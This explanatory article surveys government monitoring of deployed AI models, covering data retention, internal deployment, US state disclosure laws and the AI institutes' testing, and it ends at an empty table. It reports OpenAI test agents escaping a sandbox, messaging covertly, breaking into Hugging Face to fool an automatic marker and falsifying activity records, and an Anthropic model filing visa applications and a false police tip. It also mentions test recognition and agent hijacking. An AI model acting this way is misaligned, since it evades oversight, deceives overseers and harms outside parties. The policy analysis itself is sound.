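# Government-Run Continuous Monitoring of Deployed AI Models

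## What does it mean for a government to monitor a deployed AI model?

A government monitors deployed AI models when a public authority observes how the models behave and what people do with them in real use. These are mainly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A company that trains such a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer. A government can rely on self-reports, which contain information it has only because the developer supplied it, or it can watch models in use with its own instruments. People disagree about whether governments should build such instruments and what they would see with them.

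Some governments already have AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that was previously called the AI Safety Institute and CAISI.

### The path of a request

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses Duolingo Max, a language-teaching application that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, as an example. When a learner types a question, an application of this kind usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see, such as telling the model to act like a patient tutor. The company behind the application knows who the learner is, what the learner typed and how the model replied.

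The application then sends the package through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. The package goes to an endpoint, the network address of a particular model. Whoever runs the endpoint is the host. OpenAI hosts its own models, while the French developer Mistral has also placed one of its models on Microsoft's cloud. The host checks the account, runs the model, perhaps passes the text through a safety filter, and returns the answer to the application, which shows it to the learner.

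At this point the host can write a log, a stored record of the request and the model's response, with or without their text. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that all four count the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in every request and tie requests to an authenticated account. The account normally belongs to the application company, so the host knows which business sent the request but may not know which learner typed it. If the model calls an outside tool, such as a database, the tool's operator also receives part of the exchange. OpenAI warns customers that such third-party services keep data under their own policies.

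Who keeps the text and for how long depends on the route. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

| Route to the model | Who stores prompts and responses | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model through OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default; approved customers can opt out |
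| Claude model through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days as a rule; up to 2 years if a safety classifier flags the chat |
| Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, which does not pass them to Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon Bedrock | Neither Amazon nor Anthropic | No retention |
| Downloaded model on a private machine | Whoever runs the machine | As long as they like |

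The Amazon rows show that a developer can't always see how its own model is used. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's staff operate, and the developer has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts. A government that asked Anthropic alone for usage records would therefore miss the text of everything that passes through Bedrock.

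The last row concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't see how they are used. Many users of these models rent servers from a cloud company, which could keep records. Stein and colleagues observe that when people run the models on their own hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, and nobody can easily collect usage data at scale.

### Use by the public, by businesses and inside the developer

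A deployed model is one in real use, which happens in three settings. The first is public deployment, where anyone with an account can talk to the model on a website or in an app. The developer is often also the host and the application company, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, so one company holds nearly the whole record. The second is business deployment, where other firms reach the model through an API and build it into their own products, so the record is spread along the path just described.

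*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment, the less familiar kind, as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is past development and does real work there, such as writing code or running experiments, often under looser rules than customers get. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code or launch training runs. Internal use doesn't produce the signals that public use does, such as user complaints, press coverage or analysis by outside researchers.

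A government that monitors only publicly available models may be watching models less advanced than those developers use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, starts from the premise that the world's most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

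### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers and AI institutes run useful tests on models before release, but these tests have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the American centre, then still called CAISI, points out that the tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may give different answers to the same input. It adds that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, an ability known as test recognition, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

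Even a perfect test would become outdated, because deployed systems keep changing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. A developer can retrain the model or compress it to run more cheaply. It can also keep the same model but change the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools the model may call, or the routing that decides which version handles a request. None of these changes requires a new endpoint name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months it used that name for ten documented releases. The system can also differ by host. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

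Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could match the model now answering requests to the one in the published safety tests. Of the nine developers they studied, seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the deployed model was the one tested. A government relying on public documents therefore could not tell whether the two were the same. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The study measured disclosure, so it does not show how often an unannounced change makes a model more dangerous.

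Users also find new purposes that no tester thought of, and they connect models to software that extends what the models can do. Ansari notes that a model can also gain ability after training when it gets more computing time per question, or when someone runs it in a loop with memory and tools.

### Probes, privileged access and live data feeds

A probe is a test request that an authority sends to a deployed model from outside to record how it answers. With just an ordinary account, an official could send the same few hundred questions to an endpoint every night and store the replies. The authority chooses the questions, the timing and whether to identify itself, but the developer controls everything behind the endpoint, including the label identifying which model replied. The developer also writes the terms of service. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have clauses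 that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read to cover it, though most of these target competitors, and it is unclear how they would apply to a public authority. A larger limitation is that probes show only how a model answers the government's questions, not what anyone else asks it. Probes also can't be used on a model that has no outside endpoint, which rules out most internal deployment.

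Privileged API access is a connection to the model that the developer gives the authority but not ordinary customers. It might give access to a version without safety filters, the model's reasoning before it answers, or its internal workings. Rao and colleagues cite a "growing consensus" among researchers that rigorous evaluation needs access of this depth. They also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. With privileged access, the authority still writes the tests, but the developer decides what the authority can access and, unless a law or contract prevents it, when to end that access. An embedded evaluator, a government or independent tester who works inside the developer with access to its systems, could also see internal deployment. Kwon and Casper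 compare this arrangement to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

A live data feed, or telemetry, is a set of records of a model's use that a developer or host sends to an authority automatically and regularly. The records could be bare counts of requests by region or include the text of conversations. Telemetry is the only one of the three instruments that shows real use at scale. Stein and colleagues cite a precedent in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies. The authority may decide which fields the feed contains, but the company's own software fills them in. For this reason, Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is true. In Ansari's analysis, most of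 the commercial technology for governing models in use already exists, but it is reliable only while the company serving the model cooperates.

A feed, like a self-report, therefore originates inside the company. But in a self-report, someone at the company decides what to mention and how to word it. This is true even of incident reports, in which a developer notifies an authority that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. Reporting laws now require these notices in some cases. A feed includes routine entries as well as alarming ones, and token counts that also appear on customers' bills are harder to distort than prose.

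Monitoring also differs from a one-off evaluation because it is repeated. The AI institutes' tests of new models describe only one version on one date, even when they are fully independent in design. Repeated tests give the authority a baseline, so it can detect a change in behaviour and say roughly when it happened. Because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the authority has to ask often enough to tell a real shift from noise. Repeated review of usage records also reveals patterns that no single entry contains. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required text from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days on every platform, and it gives this reason for the rule. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and espionage campaigns that become visible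 only across many requests.

"Continuous" monitoring need not happen every second. The definition Rao and colleagues adopt covers any measurement of a system in operation, whether or not the measurement is continuous, and they list how often to measure as an open question.

### An early case for government leadership

In October 2024 Stein and colleagues argued that governments should lead this monitoring. They claimed that harm comes from how people and institutions use AI, so information gathered before release cannot fully predict it. Companies hold most of the information about use and have little incentive to publish it. Charities, journalists and academics had done much of the monitoring up to then, with small budgets and mostly public sources. A government can compel disclosure, receive confidential data as a neutral party, pay for analysis and act on the findings.

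Information about deployed models can be divided into three kinds. Integration and model use covers which businesses and sectors build on which models, information that hosts usually hold. Application use covers what people do with the resulting products, which the application companies usually know. Impacts and incidents covers the resulting harms and near misses, which someone generally has to observe in the world, for example through surveys or incident reports.

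Much of the paper's argument depends on connecting different kinds of data, as the word "interconnected" in its title suggests. The paper gives screening job applications as an example of a task where AI may discriminate. Complaints from rejected applicants do not reveal a cause on their own. If integration data showed that many recruiters' tools ran on the same model, and application data showed that those tools were ranking candidates, an official could begin to ask whether one model was repeating the same bias across an industry. The paper also argues for linking findings to remedies, and cites research on hospitals suggesting that incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow.

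This is a position paper that draws its evidence by analogy from medicines, transport and other regulated industries. It acknowledges that some of this evidence is mixed. For example, accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. The paper also proposes less independence than its conclusion might suggest. Companies would still supply most of the data governments request, by agreement or by law, and the proposal makes almost no use of probes. The paper's influence is easier to trace than its effects; by March 2026 its lead author was at AISI and was among the outside reviewers whom Rao and colleagues thanked.

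Government monitoring drew objections from the start, several of them in the same paper. Users expect privacy and type personal matters into their prompts. Monitoring also needs funding, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor. An earlier article, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), went further and warned that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian. It mentioned the option of limiting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous systems or work in high-risk industries. Supporters of public monitoring reply that a government without its own information has to take a developer's word on whether a model is safe. The effect on privacy depends on how the government gets that information. Probes don't expose users' conversations, but they also don't show how people actually use the model.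 A feed of full conversations would show officials much more about misuse, but it would also expose the conversations of people who aren't misusing the model.

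## What do developers' own reports leave out?

California, New York and Illinois each require by law that the largest developers report on the safety of their own models, and since October 2026 the White House has also demanded incident reports. Government monitoring would add to this reporting or replace part of it, so its value depends on what those reports miss. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and found that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

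### What the three state laws require

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. "Frontier" models are the most powerful of their day. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the law focuses on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

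Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for developers. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and post a report on their website before offering a new frontier model to others. They must also send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

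The public sees only the framework and the pre-release report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks from internal use as confidential. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts both from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks such as exposing trade secrets.

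Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template, under which developers publish a safety framework and report incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, but will allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds that the state's emergency agency must set up a way for the public to report incidents too.

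The states can do little to check what they receive. Early versions of the New York bill and a mid-2025 draft of California's would have required developers to use an outside evaluator. Lawmakers removed the requirement from both, according to CSIS, and developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer sends the state a redacted version of the audit report. Employees are another possible check. California and Illinois protect staff who raise safety concerns, but CSIS found no such protection in New York's act.

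Enforcement has barely begun. In Illinois, only the attorney general can bring a case, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In California, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

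The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three laws use one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A report of a qualifying incident needs little more than the date and a brief summary.

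### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California adopted this arrangement after a stricter bill failed. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and commissioned an expert report instead. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) proposed the approach now known as "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains disclosure laws as a response to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires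 them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

After a year of SB 53, California relies on developers' reports but still lacks most of the means to verify them. According to the Carnegie paper, the state still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The paper also treats some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Its criticism is sympathetic, and it calls the law "a critical first step". One co-author has since taken a job at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, both interested parties. California has begun to act on evaluation. In September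 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent audits, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### The federal requirement of October 2026

No federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents. But on 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, told developers that reporting was "not optional".

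*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full statement and describes what prompted it. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials said the department processed none of them and nobody had broken into its systems. Separately, Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

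The demand applies to every AI company. Developers must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and work with whoever was affected. This covers far more than the state laws do, because it sets no minimum level of injury or damage. The statement is also much vaguer, since it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline in hours or days. It cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding between President Trump and leading developers. Curi and colleagues noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

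A week later, the government still had no system for carrying out the requirement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The task force gave itself 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI firms. So far the demand is a political instruction to self-report, and it gives officials no way to find incidents that a developer has missed or concealed.

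### Who detected the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The test, run with some safeguards turned off, measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The table shows who noticed what and whom they told. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report.

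| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
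| 5–6 July | After a second alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the software, about the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself | Hugging Face told the public |
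| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed OpenAI unusual account activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | OpenAI's responders began investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and the two companies matched their evidence | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
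| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. But by then, eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents getting onto the internet, and the victim had already announced the break-in. OpenAI detected the attack partly by luck, because the 19 July alert came from the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face then supplied half of the evidence that linked the two cases.

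SB 53 played no part in this disclosure. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That fairly describes the law, although the attack resembles the kind of event that people had in mind when they asked for such laws. Some officials may have known more than the public did. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

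In July, Arnold and Llerena reached Snow's conclusion, but more hesitantly. They thought the attack might satisfy parts of the fourth category, but public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, investigators established that agents had worked on altering the records of their own activity. The risk condition would still have been hard to meet, but the sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that the law makes a report depend on facts that often emerge only after an investigation.

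### What emerged later

OpenAI's first public account of the attack was seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a detailed technical report at the end of July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff disclosed the message board and said that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. The longer report of 26 August added the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. It also showed that OpenAI did not know about the attack until about a week after it happened.

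On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

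METR also revised the early explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. It concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, so that they could fool it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. This is a problem for any reporting system, because an honest developer could pass on records that its own model had altered.

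METR's investigation was external, but OpenAI largely set its terms. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's handling of its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, though METR stated that no removal affected its conclusions, apart from cases it marked. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

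OpenAI gave the investigators more access because they complained. It had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back to clear up questions about the data, and then a third time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they reported that the earlier set was incomplete. METR praised this openness and said it made the report much stronger. A report based only on the first visit would have relied on weaker evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known how much was missing.

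Uninvited investigators have found agent activity on websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) drew on six sets of independent investigators, who traced messages from OpenAI's agents on more than ten such sites. They could do this because the agents had left traces on the open internet. Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026) included OpenAI's reply that its review had so far found nothing matching the Hugging Face attack. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed data from some US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

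### Why developers disclose, and why they don't

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and nineteen other groups wrote to US Senate leaders that developers had not been "fully transparent" about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter asked for binding rules and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The summer's events partly support this complaint, but they also show that much of what the public knows came from developers.

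Only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, the alerts and the internal decisions about them. It published many details that embarrassed it and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and quotes agents acknowledging, as they worked, that their actions were probably unauthorised. The same post reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during such a run. OpenAI found this after the attack by reviewing the models' recorded reasoning, actions and answers, which an outsider without those records could not have done.

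Developers have reasons to be candid. They want other companies to fix shared weaknesses, and they want lawmakers and customers to trust them. Sometimes they expect the facts to come out anyway. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so silence would probably not have protected OpenAI for long. But this pressure from outside exists only when a model harms someone outside the company who notices, so it is absent when an incident stays inside the developer.

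Developers also have strong reasons not to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. In October, for example, Anthropic found and reported past incidents, and White House officials publicly described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent". A rival that had searched its records less carefully would have had nothing to report and would have avoided such criticism. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models had escaped their controls, KQED pointed out that the other developers' silence did not prove that their models had not done the same. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks.

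Badly designed rules can make this worse. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to assess less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting such a minimum, keeping reports confidential and letting companies combine incidents anonymously. Outside investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a similar problem. METR acknowledged that its researchers worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions.

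A developer's report can lack information for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The developer may know something and leave it out. OpenAI's August report did not include the instructions it had given the agents, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about them (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). An authority with the power to demand documents could get those instructions. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

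Delay is harder to judge. More than two months passed between when someone at OpenAI first saw the message board and when it was publicly disclosed. OpenAI attributes part of the delay to poor communication, saying that the team that saw the activity in May and the leaders who handled the July alert did not have the same information. A legal deadline for reporting incidents might have pushed the company to fix that, but only if the law counted agents getting onto the internet as an incident even before they had hurt anyone. The undisclosed websites are harder still to classify, because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI knew about some of them and said nothing or hadn't found them yet.

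Finally, a developer may not know that an incident has happened. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were attacking another company, and Anthropic did not discover until late September that one of its models had applied for a visa in May. Reporting deadlines don't help here, since California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. Better detection would help. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for.

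## What do the British and American AI institutes do now?

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI both test advanced models with their own staff, which gives their governments some evidence that doesn't come from developers. Both have tested products that the public was already using. But most of their work is separate tests of particular models, usually with the developer's agreement, and neither has said that it monitors any deployed model continuously.

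### What the American agreements cover

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release.

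On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda. NIST's announcements summarise the agreements but do not reproduce them. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

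The May announcement mentions models already in use only once, saying that the agreements allow "post-deployment assessment and other research". NIST did not explain which models this covers, how often the centre may test them, or whether it may see records of how customers use them. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not separate tests done before release from those done after. The total averages about two evaluations a month over the 20 months since the first agreements.

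According to the announcement, developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. According to its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess how widely people adopt foreign AI systems. The page lists no equivalent task of tracking how people use American systems.

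### Testing Chinese models without the developer's consent

The centre needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the files. It has tested mainly Chinese models this way. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that November. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

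The most detailed recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished its assessment 22 days later. Its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. To check that their set-up wasn't reducing the model's performance, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores.

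The centre then compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models. Different models have taken different tests over the years, so it used a statistical method that psychologists developed for school exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It then plotted the abilities by date on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

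On this scale, GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking. The gap between GLM-5.2 and American models varied widely by subject. On one mathematics competition it scored 98.6 percent, about the same as the best American models. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it reached 21 percent of the goals, while three American models reached between 38 and 57 percent.

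The assessment also shows that a government test can add to a developer's own results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that the centre wrote itself, and that could not have been in the model's training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, on the model's safeguards, or on agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent.

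The centre tested all of these and got mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop attacks step by step in tasks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The centre treated these figures as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

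This kind of test suits a government that wants to repeat its measurements, because a downloaded file stays the same unless someone changes it. But a test of that fixed copy can't show what Z.ai's customers receive. The centre did not test the model through Z.ai's own API or other companies that host it, and it warned that doing so might give different results, especially on safeguards.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July, with the downloadable files to follow by 27 July. The institutes therefore probably accessed the model through a hosted service or with Moonshot's help. They found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave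 it initial access. The technology news site The Decoder reported that leading American models achieved the most serious level of browser attack in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 did so in any.

### What AISI can do with more money and no more power

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI but no greater authority over developers. The AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation, and Transformer notes that it has no direct regulatory powers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Through these collaborations, AISI has received internal tools and details of the companies' safeguards.

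Two comparisons with CAISSI imply that AISI spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what AISI gets, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer also counted a government loan, which brought CAISSI's total to about $15 million for 2026. It put AISI's budget at almost six times that, and its staff at more than three times CAISSI's.

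AISI evaluated more than 30 leading models between its founding in November 2023 and December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government. It has since published much more, including studies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer found that developers credited AISI with discovering several weaknesses in the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but did not credit the American centre with any.

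AISI repeats some of its measurements over time. In July 2026 it reported that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete unaided, which has been doubling every few months. These series track progress across the field as new models replace old ones. AISI has published no series that tracks a single deployed model for unannounced changes.

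Two other projects are more closely related to monitoring. In one, to learn what tasks AI agents perform, AISI developed what it calls a "monitoring method" and analysed 177,000 software tools built for them. This is evidence about real use, though it comes from the tools rather than users' requests. In the other, AISI staff attack the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own models, and report where those monitors fail. These reports may help a government that can't watch a model itself judge whether to trust the company's own monitoring.

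### Joint tests of products already in use

The institutes came closest to overseeing deployed models in 2025, when both tested the defences of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products before and after release. The table draws on the accounts the companies published on 12 September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

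| What they tested | Access | Flaws reported | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
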